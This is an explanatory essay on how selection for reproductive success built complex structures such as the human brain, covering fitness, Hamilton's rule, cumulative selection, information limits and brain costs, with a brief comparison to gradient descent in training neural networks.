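# How selection for reproduction produced the complexity of the human brain, and what this suggests about trained AI systems

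## Reproduction as the criterion of natural selection

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits become more common in a population because the individuals that have them leave more offspring than others do. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace made the idea public in 1858, and biologists still use it to explain why living things suit their surroundings so well. The criterion is only reproductive success, yet selection by it produced the human brain, which has tens of billions of neurons and underlies hunger, love, worry about what the neighbours think, care for children and storing food for the winter. It is puzzling that so simple a criterion could produce so complex an organ, though part of the difficulty comes from words like "fitness", "goal" and "purpose", which have everyday meanings that do not apply in the theory.

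The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* entry retells Darwin's example of wolves. Some wolves have longer legs than others and run faster, so they catch more prey. Fewer of them starve, and they leave more pups, which inherit the long legs. Over generations, long legs spread through the population.

### What selection requires

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that a population evolves as long as three conditions hold. Individuals differ in body and behaviour (variation). Individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates in a given environment (differential reproduction). Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (inheritance). In 1978, Lewontin restated the third condition so that offspring inherit the traits themselves rather than the rate of reproduction,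 which is closer to how most people picture inheritance.

The list includes neither genes nor scarcity. Lewontin pointed out that inheritance through culture would also suffice. Selection can occur without scarcity, although Darwin came to the idea of natural selection by reading Malthus on overpopulation. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other.

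Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls Lewontin's list perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory, but philosophers have found cases that it does not fit well. A variant that breeds twice as fast as another will spread even if both leave the same average number of offspring. In other cases, all the conditions seem to hold but the population does not change, because selection keeps the mixture of variants steady. These examples matter for an exact definition, but they do not affect the ordinary case, in which a heritable trait that raises reproduction spreads.

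### Fitness

Fitness is the expected reproductive success of a type of organism in a given environment. Biologists measure it in several ways, which Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026), in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, set out. Absolute fitness, *W*, is the expected number of surviving offspring per individual over one full life cycle. Relative fitness, *w*, compares types with one another, and most models in population genetics use it. If type *i* makes up a share *p* of an asexual population, its expected share in the next generation is

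p_i(t+1) = p_i(t) × w_i / w̄

where w̄ is the average relative fitness of the whole population. Take a population in which half the individuals have a fitness of 1.1 and the other half a fitness of 1.0. The average is 1.05, so the fitter half grows from 50 percent of the population to about 52.4 percent in one generation. In this simple model, that multiplication is all there is to selection.

Survival counts toward fitness only insofar as it leads to offspring. *Evaluating the Adaptive Fitness of Circadian Clocks and their Evolution* recounts a fable that the biologist Michael Menaker told his students, in which a mighty lion rules his pride into old age but has zero fitness because he is sterile. A weaker lion who mates in secret and dies young has higher fitness.

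The word "expected" in the definition addresses an old objection. If "the fittest" simply means "those who leave the most offspring", then the claim that the fittest leave the most offspring is empty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* entry, most philosophers of biology reply that fitness is a probabilistic disposition, comparable to fragility. A fragile glass may never break, and a fit animal may be killed by lightning before it has young. Chance also eliminates most new mutations that are only slightly beneficial. J. B. S. Haldane calculated that a new mutation with a small advantage *s* escapes early extinction with a probability of about 2*s*, so a mutation that gives its bearers 1 percent more offspring on average has roughly a 2 percent chance of establishing itself.

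"Reproduce more" is a fair summary of the criterion, but it also leaves open which number to compute, and no single formula covers every circumstance in which selection operates. A type that has two offspring every year and a type that alternates between one and three both average two, yet after two years the steady type has multiplied by four and the variable type only by three. The speed of reproduction can matter too. Smith and colleagues describe a type with a birth rate of 0.2 and a death rate of 0.1 per unit of time, which gives two offspring per average lifetime and a growth rate of 0.1. If both rates double, the lifetime total stays at two but the growth rate rises to 0.2, so the faster-living type gains ground in a population recovering from a disaster.

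### Relatives and Hamilton's rule

An animal's genes also reach later generations through its relatives. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, coined the term inclusive fitness for a measure that accounts for this. The measure counts an individual's own offspring, removes the effects of its neighbours' help or harm on that number, and adds the individual's effects on its neighbours' reproduction, each weighted by relatedness. The weight is one-half for a full sibling, one-quarter for a half-sibling and one-eighth for a cousin. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, explain that the subtraction prevents double counting. Without it, the same offspring would count towards both the helper's total and that of the animal it helped.

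Hamilton's rule follows from this bookkeeping. Selection favours a costly act of help when

rb > c

where, as van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, defines the terms, *b* is the fitness benefit to the recipient, *c* the cost to the donor and *r* the relatedness between them. Suppose an animal gives up two offspring of its own so that another can raise five more. If the other is a full sister, the gain is ½ × 5 = 2.5, which exceeds 2, and the behaviour spreads. If she is a half-sister the gain is only 1.25 and it does not.

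Field evidence fits the rule, although some of it rests on few cases. In *Adopting kin enhances inclusive fitness in asocial red squirrels*, Gorrell, McAdam and colleagues (2010) found five adoptions among 2,230 litters over 19 years. Each orphan was related to the female that adopted it, and the benefit to the orphan, discounted by relatedness, exceeded the female's own reproductive loss. Females never adopted orphans that had no kin nearby.

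Researchers still dispute how far the rule extends. Van Veelen reports agreement that it works where costs and benefits simply add up, and derives more complicated rules for situations where they interact. Wild and West defend inclusive fitness against Fromhage and colleagues, who want to replace it with a quantity that also credits an individual with the help it receives. That replacement still counts effects on relatives, which matters for understanding human motives because it means care for a child or a sister can spread under the same criterion that spreads long legs in wolves.

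### Why a person eats

An adaptation is a trait that exists because it raised the fitness of ancestors who had it. Whether a trait is an adaptation therefore depends on its past effects. Hunger is an adaptation because it kept ancestors fed, and it would remain one even if food became so plentiful that hunger did more harm than good. The ability to read a menu helps a person get dinner today, but writing is far too recent for selection to have produced the human brain for reading.

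In 1961 the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr popularised the distinction between ultimate and proximate explanations. An ultimate explanation gives the reason selection produced a trait. Hunger, for example, is an adaptation because ancestors who ate when their reserves ran low left more descendants. A proximate explanation describes how the trait works in the living organism. When a person's stomach is empty, their hormones change, and they feel hungry and eat. Two years later Nikolaas Tinbergen, who studied animal behaviour, divided these explanations further into four questions.

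| Tinbergen's question | Kind of explanation | Answer for eating |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism: how does it work? | Proximate | An empty stomach releases the hormone ghrelin, which acts on neurons in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain. The person feels hungry and looks for food. |
| Development: how does it arise in a lifetime? | Proximate | A newborn sucks by reflex. A child learns from family and experience what counts as food and when to expect it. |
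| Function: how did it help reproduction? | Ultimate | Ancestors who sought food when they needed it survived and raised more young. |
| Evolutionary history: what did it come from? | Ultimate | Feeding is older than brains. People inherited their controls on appetite from earlier vertebrates, and the hypothalamus helps to regulate feeding in fish and mice too. |

The four answers are compatible because they address different questions. "Because I was hungry" is a correct and complete reply to one, and "because ancestors who ate had more descendants" is a correct reply to another. It is a mistake to treat the ultimate explanation as a hidden motive, as though the person at the fridge secretly wanted grandchildren. A person who cannot have children gets just as hungry. Organisms carry out the adaptations they have inherited, generally without working out what would maximise their fitness.

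### A criterion without a purpose

The theory of natural selection includes the claim that selection has a criterion, which is reproduction. It is easy to infer from this that selection has a purpose, and then that organisms have reproduction as their goal, but neither claim is part of the theory.

Lewontin describes an experiment that shows how little a criterion of selection presupposes. Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed RNA, a molecule that can carry genetic information, with its chemical building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced variants, and under certain conditions some of these replicated faster than the original and came to dominate the mixture. One variant resisted a substance that slows copying. Both it and the original doubled every minute without the substance, but with it the variant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1 minutes.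 At these slower rates, an hour of unchecked growth from equal numbers would leave about 42,000 copies of the resistant variant for each copy of the original. Copying speed determined which RNA became more common, although RNA has no desires. The experimenters had a purpose, but the same chemicals would have behaved the same way in a pond.

Natural selection has no purpose, and the idea that it does gets some of its appeal from Darwin's comparison with animal breeding. A breeder picks the parents with a certain dog in mind. In nature, some animals die before they breed and others do not, and the difference depends partly on heritable traits. Nature "selects" only in the sense that the outcome resembles what a breeder might have achieved.

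Biologists often write as though animals were trying to maximise their fitness, though the careful ones make clear that this is a manner of speaking. Hamilton wrote that each organism "appears to be attempting" to maximise its inclusive fitness. Wild and West italicise "as if" when they make the same point, and call the description an approximation. It is useful because biologists can often predict behaviour by asking which act would best serve fitness. But such predictions can also succeed for a bacterium, which has no goals in any ordinary sense, so their success with a human being is no evidence about what that person wants. Finding that out requires studying the proximate mechanisms.

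The outer objective of a search process is the criterion by which it keeps or changes what it produces. In evolution, this criterion is reproductive success. Nothing in the process has to represent the criterion or care about it, and some critics doubt that fitness is a target at all.

### Simple to state and hard to satisfy

Reproductive success, like winning at chess, is simple to define but hard to achieve. If a bird lays as many eggs as it can, the parents must divide the same food among more chicks, and all of them may starve where a smaller brood would have survived. The right number of eggs depends on the food supply, which depends on the weather and on what other birds are eating. The parents also have to avoid predators throughout.

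The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a proposal to define fitness as success in solving the "design problems" that an environment sets. It objects that there are as many such problems as there are features of the environment that affect survival, and that this number is probably uncountable. Competition adds more problems, since each new strategy for leaving more descendants provokes counter-strategies. This is a good objection to the definition, and it also helps explain how selection for reproduction could produce something as complex as the human brain, because a simple criterion can be arbitrarily complex to meet. The criterion does not require complexity, since bacteria have met it for billions of years without a single neuron. The reasons a large brain was worth having must therefore lie in the circumstances in which human ancestors had to reproduce and the traits they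 had already evolved.

Engineers train artificial neural networks on outer objectives that are about as short. A network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The loss is a number that measures how badly the network did on its training data; for a language model it is usually low when the model gave a high probability to the word that actually came next, and high when it did not. Gradient descent calculates, for each parameter, how a slight change would affect the loss, and then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it:

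θ_new = θ_old − η × ∂L/∂θ

Here θ is a parameter, *L* is the loss and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Training repeats this step many times. The formula has no term for grammar or arithmetic, just as the formula for relative fitness has no term for hunger.

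## How repeated selection builds complex structures

The formula for relative fitness multiplies each type's share of a population by how well that type reproduces. If the set of types is fixed, the fittest one takes over and change stops. No type present at the start could have had anything as complex as an eye or a brain. For such structures to evolve, the population needs a supply of new variants, and these have to be modifications of what selection has already made common.

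Suppose an animal has a flat patch of light-sensitive cells on its skin that can detect a passing shadow. Copying errors in DNA, known as mutations, make its offspring differ a little, and one of them has a slight dent in the patch (variation). The rim of the dent shades different cells depending on where the light comes from, so this animal can tell roughly which side a predator is on, and it tends to leave more young (selection). The young inherit the dent (retention). After many generations, nearly every animal in the population has the dent, so new mutations occur in animals that already have it. A mutation can now sharpen the image by narrowing the mouth of the dent, which was impossible when the patch was flat.

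In cumulative selection, each round starts from the improvements that earlier rounds kept. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, contrasts this with a stack of sieves. The sieves select gravel many times, through finer and finer meshes, but every small stone at the bottom was already in the pile at the top.

### Guessing a phrase

In 1986 the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins used a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, to show how much retention matters. Arthur turns the example into a combination lock with 23 wheels, one for each letter. Every wheel carries the whole alphabet, so a spun wheel stops at the right letter with probability *p* = 1/26. He then calculates the average number of tries needed to get a phrase of *L* letters from an alphabet of *b* letters.

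If a combination lock doesn't hold correct letters in place between tries, all 23 letters have to be right on the same try. With 26 possible letters in each position, random guessing takes an average of 26²³ tries, or about 3.5 × 10³².

Now suppose the lock keeps correct letters, but only in order from the left. The first letter takes 26 tries on average. Each of the other 22 letters adds an average of 25, because it is sometimes already correct when the letter before it locks. The average total is 26 + 22 × 25 = 576 tries.

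If the lock keeps any correct letter wherever it appears, the search is faster still. With *d* letters still wrong, the chance that the next try corrects one of them is about *d*/26, so the average wait is about 26/*d* tries. The wait grows from about one try for the first letter to 26 for the last, and the total is about 97 tries.

| What the lock keeps | Expected tries | For Dawkins's phrase | At one try per second |
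|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | b^L | 3.5 × 10³² | About 10²⁵ years |
| Correct letters, in order from the left | L/p − (L − 1) | 576 | Under 10 minutes |
| Any correct letter | About (ln L + 0.577)/p | 97 | About a minute and a half |

The gap widens as the phrase gets longer. One extra letter multiplies the time for random guessing by 26, but it adds only 25 tries to the ordered search and about one to the unordered search. Adding more guessers helps little. Arthur calculates that a billion random tries should find a sequence of about 6 letters, and that a billion searchers making a billion tries each should find one of only about 12.

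The two cumulative searches differ in which intermediate stages they allow, which Arthur illustrates with a word game. Turning HEAD into TAIL takes four changes if the intermediate stages can be any string of letters. If every stage has to be an English word, it can be done in five, through HEAL, TEAL, TELL and TALL, but for some pairs of words no route exists. Organisms face a similar restriction, since every intermediate form has to survive and breed. This closes some routes to a complex organ, but usually more than one is open, so Arthur treats the ordered and unordered times as bounds on a realistic search.

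A lock is a single object that doesn't reproduce, so it does not evolve by natural selection in Lewontin's sense. The search is fast because the lock keeps partial successes, and reproduction is only one way to keep them. Arthur also counts gradient descent as cumulative selection, while granting that its changes are not purely random.

### What the fixed target leaves out

In the model, someone sets the phrase in advance, and each letter is judged by whether it matches that future result. Nothing in nature makes that comparison. A dent in a patch of cells spreads if it helps the animals that have it now, whether or not it is a step towards an eye. Arthur says that evolution does not search for a target. He uses the model to work backwards from an existing complex structure and ask whether small changes could have produced it in a reasonable time. The model shows that they could if enough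 of the intermediate stages were useful. Biologists have to study eyes to find out whether the stages that led to them were useful.

In the lock, a correct letter also helps regardless of what the other wheels show, but the effect of a mutation often depends on which others an organism already has. Biologists picture this as a fitness landscape, in which every possible genome has a height equal to its fitness and a population tends to climb. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) describes two extremes in a standard model. If sites in the genome do not interact, the population always reaches the fittest possible genome, and from a random start it changes about three-quarters of the sites on the way. If every site interacts with every other, the landscape is so rugged that a genome of 5 million sites gets stuck after about 17 beneficial mutations,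 on a small local peak where any single further change lowers fitness. Cumulative selection therefore builds complex structures only where long uphill paths exist, and a model with a single smooth peak assumes that they do.

The 97 tries also can't be read as a number of generations. Chance eliminates most useful mutations while they are still rare, and the rest take time to spread through a population. Predators, parasites and competitors evolve too, so what counts as an improvement keeps changing.

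Arthur calls an adaptation complex when a random search would take extremely long to find it. A row of 23 As is as complex by that measure as the line from *Hamlet*, although it has far less structure. Selection does not favour elaborate structures for their own sake. Fish that moved into dark caves lost their eyes, because eyes use energy and no longer helped.

### The error threshold

A correct letter in the lock stays correct for ever. Mutations, however, hit useful stretches of DNA as well as useless ones, so a lineage can lose what it has gained. Arthur represents this by letting each correct wheel spin again with a small probability ν on every try. If the wrong wheels spin every time and the lock keeps letters in any order, losses balance gains once the share of correct letters is

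π = 1 / (1 + (b − 1)ν)

When ν is 0.001, about 98 percent of the letters are correct at any time, and the phrase is complete on more than half of all tries. When ν is 0.04, only half the letters are correct. The full phrase appears on about one try in 8 million and disappears again within the next few tries.

The error threshold is the copying error rate above which errors destroy gains faster than selection can make them. Arthur puts it at 1/((b − 1)(L − 1)) for this version of the lock, or about 0.0018 for Dawkins's phrase. The decline around that value is gradual, so the exact figure depends on how long a wait counts as reasonable. More importantly, the threshold falls as the sequence gets longer, so a lineage can maintain a long set of instructions only if it copies them accurately.

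The chemist Manfred Eigen raised this problem in 1971 for the earliest forms of life, which presumably made many errors when copying their genes. His work and earlier work by Haldane suggested that selection can maintain roughly 1/*u* functional sites, where *u* is the mutation rate per site. With one error in every 10,000 sites, that would allow only about 10,000 functional sites. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) reports that later researchers found populations can exceed this limit, notably when sexual reproduction recombines their genes. Organisms may still live close to some such limit. *Drake's rule as a consequence of approaching channel capacity* (Shadrin and Parkhomchuk, 2014) presents a model in which the genome of any species is near its maximum storage capacity, with a mutation rate near the highest it can tolerate.

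### Programs that evolved a logic function

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) studied cumulative selection without a target sequence. They used Avida, a software platform in which short programs copy themselves imperfectly and compete for the energy they need to run. Each population began with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could only replicate. Each position could hold any of 26 instructions, which gives about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible programs of that length. A new copy displaced its parent or a neighbour, so programs that replicated faster left more descendants.

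A program could get extra energy by performing any of nine logic functions on strings of 32 zeros and ones. The reward depended only on whether the output was correct. The simplest functions doubled a program's rate of energy intake, while the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match. Only one of the 26 instructions, nand, performs any logic, and EQU needs at least five nand operations coordinated with other instructions that move the data. No single mutation of the ancestor could produce even the simplest function.

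EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When the researchers withdrew the reward for one or two of the simpler functions, it still evolved in 124 of 360 populations, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But when only EQU earned extra energy, it evolved in none of 50 populations, even though they tested more genomes: about 21.5 million different ones on average, compared with 12.2 million where every function earned extra energy.

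The researchers had a complete record of ancestry, so they could trace how EQU arose. In the population they examined most closely, it appeared after 111 steps at which offspring differed from their parent. The first program to perform it had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 destroyed the function. The program had still evolved gradually, though someone who saw only the finished version might conclude that it could not have. Of the 35 instructions, 22 also served simpler functions. All but one of the required instructions that had evolved since the ancestor were in place before any program performed EQU, and a single mutation then added the last.

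Of the 111 steps leading to EQU, 45 raised fitness, 48 had no effect and 18 lowered it. The step just before EQU disabled one of the simplest functions and cut fitness by more than half, and only two programs ever had that genome. When the researchers reversed this mutation in the first program that performed EQU, it could no longer perform EQU. The mutation just before EQU was harmful in 5 of the 23 successful populations, and in 3 of those 5, EQU depended on it. A population can therefore evolve through a less fit variant if the next mutation arrives before that variant dies out.

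Lenski and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they "stacked the deck" by rewarding simpler functions from which the complex function EQU could be built. They answer that evolutionary theory requires exactly this. Darwin proposed that complex organs arise by modification of simpler ones that were already useful, and in the experiment EQU never evolved when the simpler functions weren't rewarded. The answer is fair, but the researchers chose the rewards and made them grow steadily with difficulty. The experiment shows that complex functions often evolve when simpler ones are rewarded, but not how often natural environments offer such a convenient series of steps.

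### How much selection can add in a generation

Biologists have also tried to measure the output of selection in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely alternatives, so specifying one of the four letters of DNA takes two bits. The geneticist Motoo Kimura introduced a measure of this kind in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961). He defined the information in a genome as the negative logarithm of the probability that it would arise by chance. By this measure, the phrase from *Hamlet* contains about 108 bits.

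Selection adds information by letting some individuals reproduce more than others, so the number of surplus young a species can produce limits how much information selection can add each generation. The essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives a simple version of this argument. If two parents have 16 children and 2 survive, selection picks one in eight, which adds at most 3 bits of information per generation.

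Kimura's own estimate was lower. In *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution* (1960), he set the information gain per generation at 1.44 times the substitutional load, which is the fitness a population loses while a better gene variant replaces an older one. With a load of 0.199, the gain is about 0.29 bits. At one generation a year, the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian would yield about 145 million bits, and Kimura put the total on the order of 10⁸. He derived the load from his hypothesis that evolution adjusts mutation rates and related quantities to keep the total load as small as possible, so the estimate is only as reliable as that hypothesis. Worden recalls in *A Speed Limit for Evolution: Postscript* (2022) that his 1995 paper reached a similar limit, typically "a small fraction of a bit per generation".

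Hledík and colleagues showed that the limit can be far higher. They measure information by how much selection changes the probabilities of evolutionary outcomes, compared with what mutation and chance alone would produce. They proved that the average gain per generation cannot exceed

k × N × C

where *N* is the size of the population and *k* is 1 for asexual species and 2 for sexual ones. *C* is a measure of how much fitness varies among individuals. If half a population has a relative fitness of 1.2 and the other half 0.8, *C* is about 0.03. For a sexual population of 10,000, the bound is then

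2 × 10,000 × 0.03 = 600 bits per generation

Over a million generations this allows 600 million bits, a tenth of the human genome's maximum capacity. Kimura's rate would give 290,000 bits over the same period. Hledík and colleagues doubt that human ancestors gained information at close to the maximum rate, because some selection was probably strong and therefore inefficient, and because changes in what selection favoured could have reversed earlier gains.

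The new bound is higher because it allows for weak selection at many sites at once. Under the strongest possible selection, only carriers of a new variant breed, so the variant takes over in one generation and the population gains one bit per unit of *C*. When selection is weak, variants spread or disappear mostly by chance, and selection only shifts the odds. A population can then gain up to *N* bits per unit of *C*. The researchers simulated a population in which 1,000 sites influenced one trait. Selection maintained only about 0.09 bits at each site, too little to determine which variant an individual has there, but the total across all sites was 88 bits.

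These limits do not rule out the evolution of a complex animal, but it is much harder to say how much information a genome contains. Peck and Waxman consider counting the sites where mutations tend to do harm. At least 7 percent of the human genome consists of such sites, which gives about 49 megabytes at two bits per site. But this method fails on a very rugged fitness landscape, where a genome stuck on a local peak would be harmed by a change at any site, including many that selection never altered. Animals can also acquire knowledge that does not pass through their genes. Krakauer (2011), in *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization*, argues that learning can overcome the limit on the rate at which information enters the genome.

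### Complexity that selection did not build

Some biological complexity has causes other than selection. One is genetic drift, the random change in how common gene variants are, which happens because luck partly determines which individuals breed. *The neutral theory of molecular evolution* (Kimura, 1991) reviews the evidence and defends the neutral theory, according to which drift fixed the overwhelming majority of evolutionary changes at the molecular level. Most of these changes made no difference to fitness, so most genetic differences between two species are due to chance.

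Other features, including the ability to read, are by-products. Blood is red because haemoglobin, which carries oxygen, happens to be red, and the colour itself need not ever have helped anyone. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin argued in 1979 that the way organisms develop explains some traits better than selection does.

Parts can also accumulate without any benefit, through a process called constructive neutral evolution. Suppose two proteins in a cell happen to stick together, with no effect on how either works. One then acquires a mutation that would disable it if its partner didn't hold it in shape. Because the mutation does no harm, it can spread by drift. The cell now needs both proteins where one used to be enough. If this happens repeatedly, the machinery becomes more elaborate but works no better. Arthur, who studies adaptation, finds this a convincing explanation of complexity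 in cellular machinery.

So a large number of interdependent parts is not in itself evidence of selection. The usual reply is that drift and by-products do not explain why structures suit what they do. A lens forms an image only if it is transparent, has the right curvature and sits at the right distance from the retina. Drift changes each of these properties without regard to the others or to the image, so it is very unlikely to produce the right combination. Peck and Waxman make a similar point about organisms and their surroundings. A cactus is good evidence that the local climate is dry, which it would not be if plants had acquired their traits regardless of whether they helped. Frozen Evolution's *Theory of neutral evolution* holds that drift fixes far more traits than selection does, but that only selection fixes adaptive structures.

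This reply is convincing for features that demonstrably suit a function, but not for every detail of an organ that has such features. Drift and selection also act on the same structures. In the population that Lenski and colleagues traced, nearly half of the steps towards EQU had no effect on fitness when they occurred, and a part that accumulates by accident can later become useful. Visual areas that can recover an object's shape from the light reaching the eyes are very unlikely to have arisen without selection. The number of different molecules in the brain's cells is much weaker evidence of selection, since some may be there only because the cell can no longer do without them.

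## Why surviving and reproducing came to require a large brain

Cumulative selection can build a brain when the steps towards it increase reproductive success, and whether they do depends on the problems that particular animals have to solve to reproduce.

### The ant on the beach

In *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of his book *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon described an ant walking home across a beach. The ant climbs a steep slope at an angle, goes around a pebble and stops when it meets another ant. A drawing of its path could be mistaken for the track of a skier or of a boat sailing among islands. The path is irregular and hard to describe, but Simon argued that its complexity lies in the surface of the beach. He imagined an ant-sized machine that followed a few simple rules, such as climbing steep slopes at an angle and going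 around anything it cannot cross, and suggested that it would behave much as the ant does.

Studies of real ants give this some support. *Complexity of Environment and Parsimony of Decision Rules in Insect Societies* (Detrain and Deneubourg, 2002) describes colonies whose foraging patterns vary with circumstances even though individual ants follow the same rules for recruiting nestmates.

As with the ant's goal of getting home, the difficulty of reproducing comes from the obstacles in the way. Kangaroo rats and beavers are both selected for reproductive success, but kangaroo rats live in deserts and need kidneys that lose very little water, while beavers need waterproof fur.

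But Simon's example shows how a simple ant can make a complex path, so a complicated world does not by itself explain a complicated animal. Simon suggested that human beings, too, are quite simple as behaving systems, but he limited his argument to thinking and counted a person's memories as part of the environment. That may suit a psychologist studying how people solve problems. A biologist also has to explain the tissue that stores the memories, because it had to evolve through selection and the animal has to supply it with energy.

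A more complex brain helps an animal when conditions vary, but only if the animal can perceive or learn about the variation in time to respond, and only if the benefit outweighs the extra food the brain requires. Suppose, with invented numbers, that food is in the valley on half of all days and on the hill on the other half, and that the morning wind usually indicates which. An animal that always goes to the valley eats on 50 percent of days. An animal that can use the wind eats on 90 percent of days, but its extra nervous tissue uses a fifth of its food. It keeps 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of a full ration, against 0.5 for the simpler animal. If the food were always in the valley, the simpler animal would do better, with 1.0 against 0.8. It would also do better if the food moved but the wind did not indicate where, with 0.5 against 0.4.

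### Contests with other organisms

Unlike a pebble in an ant's path, other organisms evolve in response to an organism's adaptations, which makes reproduction harder even though the criterion has not changed. Many bats find moths by making high-pitched calls and listening for the echoes. Many moths have ears that pick up these calls, and some tiger moths make clicks that interfere with the bat's sonar. The barbastelle, a European bat, calls so softly that a moth often hears it too late. Soft calls also shorten the distance at which the bat can detect its prey, so they would be a handicap if moths were deaf.

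Members of the same species also make demands on each other, for example when they compete for mates. Male side-blotched lizards in California come in three types. Orange-throated males are aggressive and take territory from blue-throated males. Yellow-throated males resemble females and sneak into the large territories of orange males to mate. Blue males guard their mates closely enough to keep yellow males away. When one type is common, another does well against it, so the proportions of the three types keep changing.

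Partners can cheat. The cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish, eats parasites off larger fish, but it would rather eat the mucus that protects their skin. When it bites a client to get mucus, the client chases it or swims away, and it bites less when other possible clients are watching. Each fish does better if it can tell how the other is likely to behave.

A formula from González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, shows why such contests keep selection from settling. They set the proportion of time an individual succeeds at a challenge at

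c / (c + d)

where *c* is its competence and *d* is the difficulty of the challenge. If both are 1, it succeeds half the time. Suppose a mutation doubles competence. Against nature, where *d* stays at 1, success rises to two-thirds, and it stays there after the mutation has spread to everyone. Against a rival, *d* is the rival's own competence. The first mutant wins two-thirds of its contests, but once every rival has the mutation too, each again wins only half. They all now pay for the extra ability, and none can give it up, because an individual without it would win only a third of the time.

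An evolutionary arms race is a series of such changes, in which each side's improvements make life harder for the other. Researchers have seen a similar escalation among competing artificial agents. Many arms races produce traits other than large brains. Rough-skinned newts, for example, evolved a powerful poison, and the garter snakes that eat them evolved nerves that resist it. Arms races can also break down. In González-Forero and Gardner's model, competition sometimes makes brain size rise and fall in cycles, or makes brains disappear. When every rival is hard to beat, extra skill gains an individual so little that it does better to stop investing in its brain and reproduce early.

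### What a human brain costs

*Australopithecus*, a genus of upright-walking African apes that lived more than two million years ago, had a brain volume of about 450 cubic centimetres, similar to that of living great apes. *Homo sapiens* and the Neanderthals reached about 1,350 to 1,500, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. Elephants and large whales have heavier brains than humans, but also much larger bodies. González-Forero and Gardner put the human brain at almost six times the size expected for a placental mammal of human body weight.

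The brain uses a lot of energy even at rest. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, uses estimates of 313 megajoules a year to maintain a kilogram of brain and 30 to maintain a kilogram of ordinary body tissue. By these estimates, a woman who weighs 51.1 kilograms and has a 1.31-kilogram brain would need about 1,900 megajoules a year to maintain her whole body, including about 410 for her brain. Her brain would use a little over a fifth of that energy, or roughly 270 kilocalories a day, although it makes up less than 3 percent of her weight. The share is far higher in children. Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the brain's demand peaks at about two-thirds of the body's resting energy use, at around the age of five.

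Growing a large brain slows the growth of a child's body. McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, notes that the brain finishes growing long before the body does, and that the delay keeps children small, vulnerable and unproductive for longer. Parents and other relatives have to feed them in the meantime. Estimates of when the human brain reaches full size range from about 5 to 12 years, compared with 2 to 5 years in chimpanzees.

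Birth is also risky because a human baby's head fits tightly in the mother's pelvis, which makes labour long and sometimes fatal without help. Even so, the newborn's brain is less than a third of its adult size, and the baby is helpless for months. Researchers disagree about whether pelvis width or the mother's energy supply does more to determine when pregnancy ends.

A few experiments have measured both the benefits and the drawbacks of larger brains. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for larger or smaller brains relative to their bodies. The large-brained females did better on a test of learning about numbers, but the large-brained fish had smaller guts and fewer young. In later work with predators present, large-brained females survived better than small-brained ones, while males did not benefit. In other cases the drawbacks seem to outweigh the benefits. In *Counter-gradient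 variation and the expensive tissue hypothesis explain parallel brain size reductions*, Nengovhela, Ivy and colleagues (2023) attribute the smaller brains of some rodents at high elevation partly to the large amount of energy that brain tissue uses.

These experiments show that the trade-off is real, but they cannot show why it came to favor larger brains in human ancestors. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) points out that brains may evolve to be larger for different reasons in different lineages.

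### Food, company and culture

Most proposed explanations of the human brain emphasise one of three kinds of benefit.

| Explanation | Problems that a larger brain helps to solve | Expected pattern across species |
|---|---|---|
| Ecological | Finding, storing and processing food | Larger brains where food is scattered, seasonal or hard to extract |
| Social | Outwitting rivals, forming alliances, cooperating | Larger brains in species with larger or more complicated groups |
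| Cultural | Learning skills from others and teaching them | Larger brains in species that learn more from one another |

The social explanation is appealing because rivals' brains grow too, so the pressure for larger brains need not end. McElreath describes the cultural explanation as a combination of the other two, since much of what people learn from each other concerns food and other practical matters. For example, a child who had to discover alone how to remove the poison from a root would probably not survive the attempt.

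Biologists have usually tested these ideas by comparing species, and the results conflict. Alex DeCasien and colleagues reported in 2017 that diet predicted primate brain size and sociality did not. Mark Grabowski and colleagues concluded in 2023 that both mattered. In *Why big brains?*, Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021) found that brain size in primates was consistently linked to ecology, particularly diet, and found some evidence for a link to sociality. In carnivores, the best predictor was home range size. Hardie and Cooney (2022) compared 1,886 bird species in *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds*. They found that brain size was strongly related to how birds forage and how developed their chicks are at hatching. Social bonds and territoriality also had effects, but in directions that contradict the social explanation.

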